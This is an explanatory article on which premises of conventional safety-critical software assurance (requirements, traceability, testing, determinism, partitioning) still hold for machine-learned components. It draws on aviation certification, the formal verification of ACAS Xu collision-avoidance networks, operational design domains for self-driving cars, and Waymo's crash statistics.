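# Which premises of conventional software assurance still hold for machine-learned components

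## What conventional software assurance takes for granted

Safety-critical software can injure or kill people if it fails. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, shuts down nuclear reactors and runs inside medical devices. Before it enters service, its makers must produce assurance, which means confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that the system will not fail dangerously more often than a stated bound. Engineers developed their established methods of producing assurance for programs that people write.

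A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps governed by numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. Engineers want such components for tasks that nobody knows how to program well by hand, such as finding a runway in a camera image through fog. Using one in an aircraft or a car raises the question of which premises of conventional assurance still hold and what could replace the others.

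### From a hazard to a released version

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the traditional process with an autopilot function that holds an aeroplane at a chosen altitude. Engineers first describe the world outside the software, including the airframe, the weather, the crew, and the sensors and how often they fail. They then write requirements for the function's effect on that world, such as keeping the altitude within a certain range, without specifying how to achieve it. Next they do hazard analysis, which looks for circumstances in which the function could lead to harm. One common technique is to consider what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. One hazard for altitude hold is an uncommanded pitch down, in which the nose drops when no one has commanded it to.

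Engineers derive safety requirements from each hazard, including a tolerable failure rate and the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. They then check that the requirements deal with every hazard. They often have to repeat this check because a safeguard can introduce a new hazard, as when a fire suppression system itself fails. They wait until the requirements cover every hazard before finalizing the specification of how the software will work, writing the code and verifying it.

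*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides verification into three parts: showing that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code not derived from a requirement is harmless. The third part often matters because a program that needs only two trigonometric functions usually includes a whole mathematical library. An assurance case, which is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that the system is safe, combines these results.

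Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, although the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and testing. They trace all the failures to the earlier work of identifying hazards and getting the requirements right. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in one angle-of-attack sensor. So the written requirements were already the weakest part of assurance for conventional software.

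An Airbus A320 experienced a brief uncommanded pitch down in 2025, and Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to flight controls. Within weeks, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered operators to return the elevator aileron computer from the suspect version, L104, to version L103+ before the next flight, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) keeps this requirement in force. The remedy was possible because operators knew which version each aeroplane carried and the evidence supporting the older version was still valid.

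### The premises

Behind these steps stand six assumptions, which engineers seldom need to spell out:

- Somebody can write down what the software must do, and does so before building it.
- The inputs have limits. The engineers know the speeds, temperatures and sensor errors that the software will meet, and they test up to the edges.
- Every line of code traces to a requirement, and every requirement to code and to tests.
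- The same input, from the same internal state, gives the same output.
- The version in service is the version that the engineers examined, and it changes only when somebody changes it on record.
- A fault in one part stays in that part. Engineers arrange this by partitioning, the separation of parts so that a fault in one cannot corrupt or delay another.

These assumptions depend on each other. A passed test is evidence about next year's flights only if the same input always produces the same output and the software version doesn't change. Partitioning lets engineers concentrate on the small part of the system whose failure could kill someone.

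### Why testing alone falls short

The assurance effort required depends on how severe a failure would be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for large aeroplanes, sets a tolerable average probability per flight hour for each class of failure. Software and hardware then receive a Design Assurance Level from A, the strictest, to E.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Level |
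|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ | B |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload, some discomfort | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The level governs how rigorously people must develop and check the software. It is not a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the 10⁻⁹ figure for civil aircraft excludes software faults. According to the FAA, assurance relies on rigour because engineers can test everything in a simple system, but in a complex one they either cannot list all the states or would have too many tests to run.

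The number of failure-free tests needed depends on the target. A protection system that acts only on demand might have a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. If its true failure probability were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of it handling 3,000 random demands without a failure would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or just under 5%. About 3,000 random demands without a failure therefore support the target at 95% confidence.

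Running 3,000 demands without a failure is manageable, but the conditions are strict. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must draw the demands at random from an accurate picture of real use, reproduce the real environment, and have a reliable way of telling a pass from a failure. The future must also resemble the past, with no slow build-up of internal state and no new attackers. They add that the number of tests becomes "astronomical" if any test fails. That seems too strong for a single failure, since the same arithmetic then gives about 4,700 demands instead of 3,000. The practical problem is that engineers repair a fault when they find it, and the repaired program is a new program, so its count starts again from zero.

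At the top of the table, the testing times become impractical. If failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and no rate looks likelier than another before testing, then after n hours without a failure the chance of surviving a further t hours is n/(n + t). When t equals n, that chance is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running for another year without failure, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, testers need a billion hours of failure-free running, or around 115,000 years. A thousand copies tested in parallel would still need more than a century. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than one failure per billion hours takes roughly three times as much testing.

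### What confidence in the design adds

The even odds hold only for someone who knows nothing about the program except its test record. Engineers who have followed the process above know much more, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to include that knowledge in the calculation.

Let p be the probability, as a matter of expert judgement, that the software contains no dangerous fault. If it contains none, it will never fail through its design. If it does contain one, nobody knows the failure rate, so the method assumes whichever rate makes the forecast worst. Write x for the chance that a faulty program would survive n hours of testing. Given that the program did survive them, its chance of surviving k times as many hours again is

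(p + (1 − p)·x^(1+k)) / (p + (1 − p)·x)

and the conservative forecast takes the x that makes this smallest. With p at 95%, the chance of another n hours is at least 98.7%, where the ignorant tester had 50%. The chance of another 10n hours is still above 96%. Bloomfield and Rushby use this tenfold extension as their working rule.

Certification can then proceed in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type may at first need confidence for only 100,000 hours, enough to cover a small fleet's first year, rather than a billion. Testing for 10,000 hours, a little over a year on one machine, will support that. The first year's flying then supplies the evidence for a larger fleet in the second. Philip Koopman, who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping from tests and accumulated mileage alone, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree. They concede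 that the earliest users bear a higher estimated risk than later ones, but find this acceptable because the risk stays tolerable throughout, provided the prior confidence was sound.

The result depends almost entirely on that prior, which supplied 95 of the 96 percentage points in the example before any testing. Test hours help by weeding out programs bad enough to fail early, but they cannot replace a judgement about the design, and that judgement is hard to check. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, observes that nobody can evaluate the standards by counting the faults and failures they prevent, because people expect to find neither in software of this quality. The long safety record of airliners is good evidence for the standards, but that evidence comes from software that people wrote and other people could read.

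### What training removes

The aviation standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, set up a joint committee on this problem in 2019. In April 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which reviews the existing standards for software, hardware and systems against the way engineers develop learned components. The committee's later summary, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), compares conventional development with machine learning. In conventional development, people design from knowledge, for other people to read, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the design comes from data, people cannot directly understand it, and its details do not trace to the intended function.

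Machine learning removes three of the usual supports for software assurance, beginning with written requirements. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from the aircraft industry, explain that the intended behaviour emerges from training and not from statements of what the system "shall" do. Engineers can still require that a network find the runway in 99 images out of 100, but the training examples define what counts as a runway in rain or half under snow. This makes errors in the data especially hard to identify, because if the data set is the specification, there is no separate specification to check it against.

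Traceability also fails for neural networks. A reviewer can ask which requirement led to a given line of flight-control code, but the same question about one weight among millions has no useful answer, since each weight contributes to many outputs. Reviewers also can't check that a network's unrequired parts are harmless. In ordinary code they can find unused library functions and show that nothing calls them, but a network's unwanted behaviour isn't in a separate part that they could find.

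The remaining loss is structural coverage, the measure of how much of a program's structure the tests exercise. In written code, a branch that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not exist. In a network, every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation. A single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, and the figure, though correct, is of no use to the engineer.

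Each of these contributed to the prior confidence p. Without them, engineers have much less reason to put p at 95%, and as p falls, the forecast approaches that of a tester who knows only the test record. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the understanding needed to rule out faults is currently infeasible for machine learning, and they rely instead on other parts of the system to monitor the learned one. EASA is trying to rebuild some of the confidence through learning assurance, which calls for systematic evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, from data collection to the trained model.

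Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned component at Level A or B. The joint committee's draft standard goes no higher than Level C and covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists a target of 31 December 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025 and had not yet responded to public comments by September 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

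Training does not obviously destroy the other premises, and engineers and regulators are trying to keep them. For each there is a question to settle:

- Can engineers give a network one function so narrow that they can write a specification for it and check it?
- Can they confine its inputs to stated conditions, and notice when the vehicle leaves them?
- Can they assure the ordinary software that runs the network separately from what the network has learned?
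- Does a network with frozen weights give the same output for the same input on the computer that will carry it?
- Who may change the weights after release, and on what evidence?
- If nobody can reconstruct how a component came to behave as it does, will the existing rules for software of unknown provenance serve?
- Can other components contain its errors, and how small must those errors be for the whole system to stay safe?
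- How many of these questions still make sense for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, whose developer never listed the tasks it would perform?

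## Giving a network one narrow function with a checkable specification

A network with one narrow job can fail in only a few ways, which engineers can list before training begins. A network that detects No Entry signs beside an airport's taxiways can miss a sign, report one that isn't there, or report a real one too late for the aeroplane to stop. Engineers can trace each error to its effect on the aeroplane and set a tolerable rate for it, as they do for altitude hold, without knowing anything about the network's weights. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) worked out the failure conditions of an AI-assisted system for lining an aircraft up with a runway.

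Besides hazards, a specification must cover the correct output for each input, which is easier to check for some narrow functions than for others. Some networks approximate an existing calculation or table, so anyone can feed the same input to both and compare the results. A network that recognises signs or runways has no comparable reference. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a network as correct if f(x) = g(x) for every input x, where f is the function the network computes and g is the true one. The paper adds that g is usually unknown, since people have only labelled examples of it.

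Pai therefore replaces correctness with an error rate, the probability that f gets an input wrong in service. The example is a sign detector that alerts a taxiing pilot. Losing the alert is a Minor failure. A fault tree, which divides a tolerable failure probability among the parts that could cause the failure, sets a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for missed signs. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available. If one detection were enough to raise the alert and misses were independent, the network could miss the sign in about 49% of images and still meet the target. If the same glare hides the sign in all 12, the tolerable miss rate falls to 0.02%. So even with a precise safety target, the tolerable miss rate per image depends on how errors in successive images are related.

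### A network that replaces a calculation

For its first attempt at approval, the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace chose Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. Engineers can still use the algorithm to check the network's answer for any input. Errors matter little because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is assigned Level D, a low assurance level.

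Collins sent the FAA a white paper on the network's design and intended use, operating conditions, training data and procedure, and test results. The two sides agreed on what would count as compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which it uses to settle questions that its existing guidance doesn't cover. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements even though the network was only a small part of a larger system. Collins engineer Kyle Ford told an industry panel that the work took more than a year and was meant to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

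The precedent is narrow. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), also of Collins, explains that Level D treats software as a black box. Developers test it against its requirements, but the rules call for very little evidence about how it works inside and none about unintended behaviour. Recommended Cruise Level therefore did not have to pass the checks that are difficult to apply to a trained network, such as tracing weights to requirements or measuring structural coverage.

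### The ACAS Xu tables

Collision avoidance is a far more demanding case. ACAS X is the planned successor to the system that warns airline crews of an impending mid-air collision, and ACAS Xu, its version for uncrewed aircraft, also recommends turns. Its designers modelled an encounter as a series of states, each defined by variables such as the intruder's distance, direction and speed. They calculated a score for each possible advisory in every state and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score. The table is an unusually complete specification because it contains an answer for every state.

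*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizontal table still exceeds 2 GB after a reduction by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines a set of 45 such networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 internal units, which together take up less than 3 MB.

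Compression on that scale introduces errors. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts any combination of distance, angle and speed, including all those between the tested ones.

### What a formal proof about a network states

A formal proof can show that every input in a set P produces an output in a set Q, even when P is infinite. For example, P might contain every state in which an intruder aircraft is directly ahead within certain distances and speeds, and Q every output that does not advise "clear of conflict". A verification tool searches for a counterexample, which is an input in P whose output falls outside Q. The property holds if the tool proves that no counterexample exists, and if the tool finds one, engineers can study that failure.

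The search is difficult because each unit in these networks has two cases. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once the tool has fixed which units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, lets units' outputs be temporarily wrong, repairs them one by one, and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs to the same unit keep failing. After it had split on about 10% of the units, it could often settle the rest without splitting.

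Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved two of them for 42 networks, ruling out a "clear of conflict" advisory in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Checking another property, about the score that "clear of conflict" receives when the intruder is distant and much slower, took about 110 hours of computing. It held for 41 networks, and the tool ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input on which one network contradicted the table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulation, and planned to retrain that network.

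One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The proof tool cannot show whether the property was badly chosen or the behaviour deserved more concern, so the weak point is again the requirement, as it is in conventional avionics.

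Without a table, engineers can check a network only against the properties they think of. Cofer describes an analysis of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The network always turned the aircraft away from an intruder flying dangerously close in the same direction, but it failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

#### Local robustness

Local robustness needs no reference answer. It rules out adversarial examples near a chosen input. An adversarial example is made by slightly changing an input that a network classifies correctly, so that the network misclassifies the changed version. A network is δ-locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every input x′ in which no coordinate differs from x by more than δ. For an image, each coordinate is the brightness of one pixel in one colour.

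Katz and colleagues checked five inputs of one ACAS Xu network. They found an adversarial example within δ = 0.05 of one input and proved that none existed within 0.025. They also proved another input robust at δ = 0.1, though the proof took four hours. Robustness therefore varies from input to input, and engineers have to set an acceptable δ for each.

Because the definition compares the network only with itself, engineers can apply it to a runway detector as easily as to ACAS Xu. But this also means that a network that gives the wrong label to x and to everything around it counts as robust there. The proof also covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs, and small independent changes to pixels describe fog and snow poorly.

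#### From the network to the aircraft

Proving a property of a network's outputs does not prove that two aircraft will miss each other. To prove that for simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used verification tools to bound the advice the network could give in each region of states. They then calculated every way an encounter could unfold if the aircraft followed that advice. They proved networks for horizontal and vertical manoeuvres safe, provided that the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed bounds. When they relaxed those bounds, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

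### How large a network the tools can handle

Verification tools have improved since Reluplex, and their developers compare them every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won. The next edition was due in Lisbon in July 2026, according to Wooding (2026) in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.

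The networks in the 2025 problems varied enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers, for classifying images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Collins network for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

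By contrast, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) considers formal verification intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. The two are easier to reconcile than they look, because a problem's difficulty depends heavily on how many units can switch between zero and a positive value within the set of inputs under study. Most units don't switch when one photograph changes slightly, and some of the VGGNet16 problems alter only a single pixel. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of flight, so a much smaller network can be at least as hard to verify.

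A problem's inclusion in the competition also doesn't mean that the tools can solve it, since a tool that runs out of time scores zero. The organisers of the vision transformer benchmark had to cut the networks to two or three layers. These networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the tools only have to determine whether changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 of its range alters the label. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

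### Keeping the table where the network errs

When a function has a complete reference table, engineers can use a simpler approach than proving properties one at a time. They run the network on every state in the table and store the table's advisory for each state the network gets wrong. Let T(x) be the table's advisory, N(x) the network's, and E the set of table states where the two differ. The hybrid system returns T(x) if x is in E and N(x) otherwise, so it agrees with the table at every state in the table. If the network makes more errors, the hybrid needs more storage but still matches the table.

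Christensen and colleagues built such hybrids for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. They trained the networks on every state in the tables and tested them on the same states. This would be a serious error in most machine learning, but here there are no unseen inputs to generalise to.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table states per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
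| States where the network matches the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both hybrids would fit on current avionics hardware. Roughly 800,000 exceptions take up almost all of the vertical system's memory, but Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

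The guarantee covers only the states in the table, but real aircraft fly between them. In flight, the hybrid first rounds the actual state to the nearest one in the table, so the network never receives an unchecked input. However, the horizontal table has 41 bearings for the full circle, an average of nine degrees apart, and the exhaustive check cannot show that advice for one bearing is safe four degrees away. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring scores instead of rounding. An earlier hybrid, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021, avoided the rounding problem by proving agreement over 304,000 continuous boxes of states, but it covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to conflict.

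Scale also limits this approach. The simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu, at similar spacing, would have about 1.2 billion states per network, which is a heavy but finite computation. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 possible values for each colour, has 256³⁰⁷² possible cases, so nobody can build an exhaustive hybrid for a camera.

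A system with a complete table may also not need a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) shows how to compress the ACAS Xu tables without errors. A binary decision diagram represents the table as a branching series of yes-or-no tests and merges branches that lead to the same results. Engineers can check properties directly on the diagram and get exact counterexamples. The network's one possible advantage is that it varies smoothly, which Katz and colleagues note can sometimes let it outperform the table. The hybrid gives up this advantage because it treats every departure from the table as an error. Assurance is therefore easiest to obtain where the network adds least to what other methods can do.

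### Which levels regulators accept

Regulators have accepted the narrow-function premise for the less severe failures and are still writing the rules.

| | Highest level at first | Learning allowed at first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | C | Offline and supervised | Guidance papers in use; rules proposed |
| FAA | No fixed ceiling; starts with low-criticality functions, such as Level D advice | Done before deployment | Case by case, through issue papers |
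| ED-324/ARP6983, the joint committee's standard | C | Offline and supervised | Draft, due at the end of December 2026 |

The draft standard has progressed slowly. Its first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, in a second issue. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic objection. It thinks the draft concentrates on the development process at the expense of the finished network, and it wants applicants to set requirements for measurable qualities of the network itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how fully the data cover the valid inputs. Engineers can measure the error of a network like Recommended Cruise Level against the old algorithm, but they can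 measure a sign detector's error only against labels.

EASA has two proposals open. The rules it proposed in November 2025 respond to the EU's AI Act, and EASA intends to extend the framework later to other areas of aviation. A revised guidance paper, Proposed Issue 03, followed on 3 June 2026 (EASA 2026). It widens the scope from machine learning to AI in general and splits the requirement to bound a network's error on new inputs into a prediction made in advance and a check made afterwards. Christensen and colleagues argue that the hybrid passes the later check automatically, but concede that the theory behind advance predictions is too loose for large networks. They compare the hybrid with EASA's objectives to argue for its approval, but EASA has not endorsed the comparison.

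Both EASA and the draft standard set their limits by the severity of failure, however simple the network. Cofer had proposed an additional route to eligibility, which would allow networks with a few numerical inputs of known range up to Level A if developers justified the absence of unintended behaviour, for example by formal proof. Under the present limits, a collision-avoidance hybrid that matches its table at every state is not eligible at Level A or B, although a camera network whose correct outputs nobody can define is eligible at Level C. EASA justifies its limits by citing the limited operating experience with machine learning and the lack of accepted assurance techniques.

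Some companies prefer to wait before trying to certify AI. Reliable Robotics, which is automating a Cessna cargo aircraft, uses only conventional algorithms in its flight-critical software. In Aerospace America's *AI Assurance and the Future of Aviation Operations*, its vice-president Brandon Suarez called certifying AI "basically a non-starter" for a start-up because there are no rules or standards to follow.

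## Limiting the inputs: operational design domains

Recommended Cruise Level and the ACAS Xu networks receive a few numbers, so engineers can state a valid range for each and reject anything outside it. A camera network receives thousands or millions of pixel values, and nobody can say which combinations are valid. Engineers instead limit the vehicle to stated operating conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD).

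The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from driving automation. The standard SAE J3016 defines an ODD as the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to operate, such as weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when no part has broken, has a similar but shorter definition. Both leave the developer to set the numerical limits. The industry body ASAM is standardising a vocabulary for domains, OpenODD, so that software can compare a written domain with measured conditions.

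### A domain for a parking car

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, wrote out the conditions for a network that detects obstacles for a self-parking car. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and it finds its own way to a free space. The safety requirement is that it must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving. They started from the hazard of a collision with a hidden pedestrian and worked back through a fault tree to the conditions that could contribute to it, such as fog, a low sun, a wet surface or high speed. They then divided each condition into measurable bands, following an industry guide:

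| Condition | Unit | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding light | lux | Sunlight, from 107.5; very dark day, 10.8 to 107.5; twilight, 0.0011 to 10.8; starlight, 0.0001 to 0.0011; overcast night, below 0.0001 |
| The car's own lights | lux | High, 50 to 150; low, below 50 |
| Rain | cm per hour | Light, below 0.25; moderate, 0.25 to 0.77; heavy, from 0.77 |
| Fog | metres of visibility | From 1,610; 805 to 1,610; 244 to 805; 60 to 244; below 60 |
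| Snow | km of visibility | Light, from 1; moderate, 0.5 to 1; heavy, below 0.5 |
| Speed | km per hour | Low, below 31; medium, 31 to 60; high, above 60 |

The bands cover every possible condition, so the table defines a domain only when engineers choose which bands to allow. A cautious domain might be limited to at least 10.8 lux of surrounding light, less than 0.77 cm of rain per hour, visibility of at least 60 metres, no snow and a speed below 31 km/h.

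The limits depend on each other. A car travelling at speed v stops in a distance of vt + v²/2a, where t is the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. If t is one second and a is 3 m/s², a plausible value for a wet surface, the car needs about 21 metres at 31 km/h and about 63 metres at 60 km/h. Visibility of 60 metres is therefore ample at 31 km/h but too short at 60 km/h.

Engineers can also adjust the limits using simulations. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance fitted a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no rules, to simulated runs in which the car did or did not stay safe. An engineer needs to review the resulting rules. For example, one set puts the car outside its domain above 43.79 km/h, but another, under the same light, fog and sun conditions, puts it back inside above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. In heavy rain above 56.64 km/h, two other sets put the car inside its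 domain when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside it when visibility is better.

### Hazards, data and the limit of operation

Once engineers have fixed the domain, they have to analyse only the hazards that can occur in it. For example, they don't need to analyse motorway merging for a car that never exceeds 31 km/h or leaves a car park. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the choice of domain largely determines the hazards, and that some approaches to assurance therefore start from the domain rather than the technology.

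Developers also use the domain to decide what data to collect. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects the training, validation and test data to suit the intended domain without critical gaps, and developers to measure performance on independent data that reflect operating conditions. For the parking car, the bands in the table combine in 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 ways, though some combinations hardly ever occur. If developers wanted 3,000 failure-free examples for each combination, they would need about four million independent labelled images, so successive frames of one video would not count.

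Testers who pool all their images can overlook conditions in which a detector performs badly. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in rain at night. If rainy nights make up 5% of the images, the overall miss rate is about 0.6%, and a developer might accept it. If the same car moves to a city where they make up 20%, the rate rises to about 2.1%, even though the network is unchanged and the car is still within its operational design domain.

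Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate failure separately for each combination of conditions, or situation. Each estimate has an uncertainty u = W/(N + W), where N is the number of observations and W is a constant, typically 2 when the only outcomes are success and failure. With W = 2, a situation with 18 observations has an uncertainty of 10%, and one with none has 100%. If the car assigns a 70% probability to rain, the method credits 70% of the observation to rain and 30% to dry weather. An overall failure estimate then weights each situation by how often the car is likely to encounter it. Herd and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects people and vehicles in road images, and found situations with poor performance or too little data that a single failure rate had hidden.

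The domain also sets the limit beyond which the system must stop, hand over to a person or switch to another way of operating. A car in a car park can stop safely almost anywhere, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its learned component needs something to hand over to. Both systems must first detect that they have reached the limit, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this check itself needs assurance.

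### Why a domain does not bound the pixels

An operational design domain restricts physical conditions such as light, rain and speed, but the network receives an image. That image also depends on everything the domain leaves unrestricted, such as a pedestrian's coat, a poster on the wall, a reflection in a puddle or dirt on the lens. Two images taken in identical light and rain can therefore differ in almost every pixel.

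Testing samples the unlisted conditions z along with the listed conditions c. If testers photograph pedestrians in one city in one summer, they measure the network's failure rate averaged over the coats, posters and puddles of that city and summer. That rate may not hold in another city, even if every listed condition stays in range. Methods that split the domain into situations have the same problem, because they treat the chance of failure within each situation as roughly constant, an assumption that Herd and colleagues state explicitly.

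Developers can move items from z to c by listing more conditions. Each new condition with two bands doubles the number of situations that need data, and developers can list only the conditions they think of. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that a pedestrian was thrown under the wheels of a Cruise self-driving taxi, and ask whether any test set would have included such an event. Limits on light, rain or speed would not exclude it. Bloomfield and Rushby add that difficult cases do not seem to "thin out" as developers work through more of them.

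The problem is much smaller for a network like Recommended Cruise Level, because engineers state its limits in the same variables that it receives and can sample the whole range evenly. They must separately check that the inputs describe the aircraft correctly, as they have always had to do with sensors.

### Noticing that the system has left its domain

The most direct method is to measure the listed conditions. Ordinary software can compare values from a light sensor, rain sensor, speedometer, map and weather forecast with the limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also feed the measured values into a Bayesian network, which models how each condition affects the others and the chance of a correct detection. In fog, the network gives a lower estimate of the obstacle detector's reliability, along with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Near a boundary, this is more useful than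 a yes or no, but the method still covers only the listed conditions. A windscreen sensor also measures conditions only at the car, so it can miss a fog bank 200 metres ahead.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data, whatever the reason. A detector computes a score for each image and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Simple scores include the network's confidence in its answer and the distance between the network's internal values for the image and those for the training images. Unlike a rain sensor, such a detector can in principle respond to a change in z.

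A monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs can miss a departure from the operational design domain. Networks often give confident answers to images unlike any they have trained on, so high confidence doesn't show that an input is familiar. Training also encourages a network to keep features that help with its task and discard the rest, and a score based on the network's internal values can't register a novelty that the network has discarded. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of danger, since an unusual poster may be harmless and a dangerous scene may consist entirely of familiar objects.

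False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. At ten images a second, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones would raise about 360 false alarms an hour. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million images would produce 95 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many false ones, but it would also delay the response and would help little if the same shadow caused false alarms in consecutive images.

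Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a design in which the vehicle keeps a model of its surroundings, predicts what its sensors will report next and treats a large error as a "surprise". If another vehicle it has been tracking suddenly disappears, the system could infer that something undetected, such as a white truck against clouds, is blocking the view, and change lanes as a precaution. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this design to provide only modest confidence. It responds to prediction errors, so it would not flag a row of traffic cones that stays where the model predicts.

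### Waymo inside its domain and at the edge

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, limits where and when its driverless cars operate, and its safety record within those limits is good. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million of its miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Over that distance, those rates amount to about 64 crashes for Waymo and 203 for human drivers, a difference too large to be chance.

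These figures are strong evidence that a system built on learned perception can drive more safely than people in a domain chosen by its operator. Road crashes happen often enough to compare their rates, unlike catastrophic failures in airliners. But the figures are averages, so they cannot reveal a weakness in a situation that makes up a tiny share of the miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also cautioned in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

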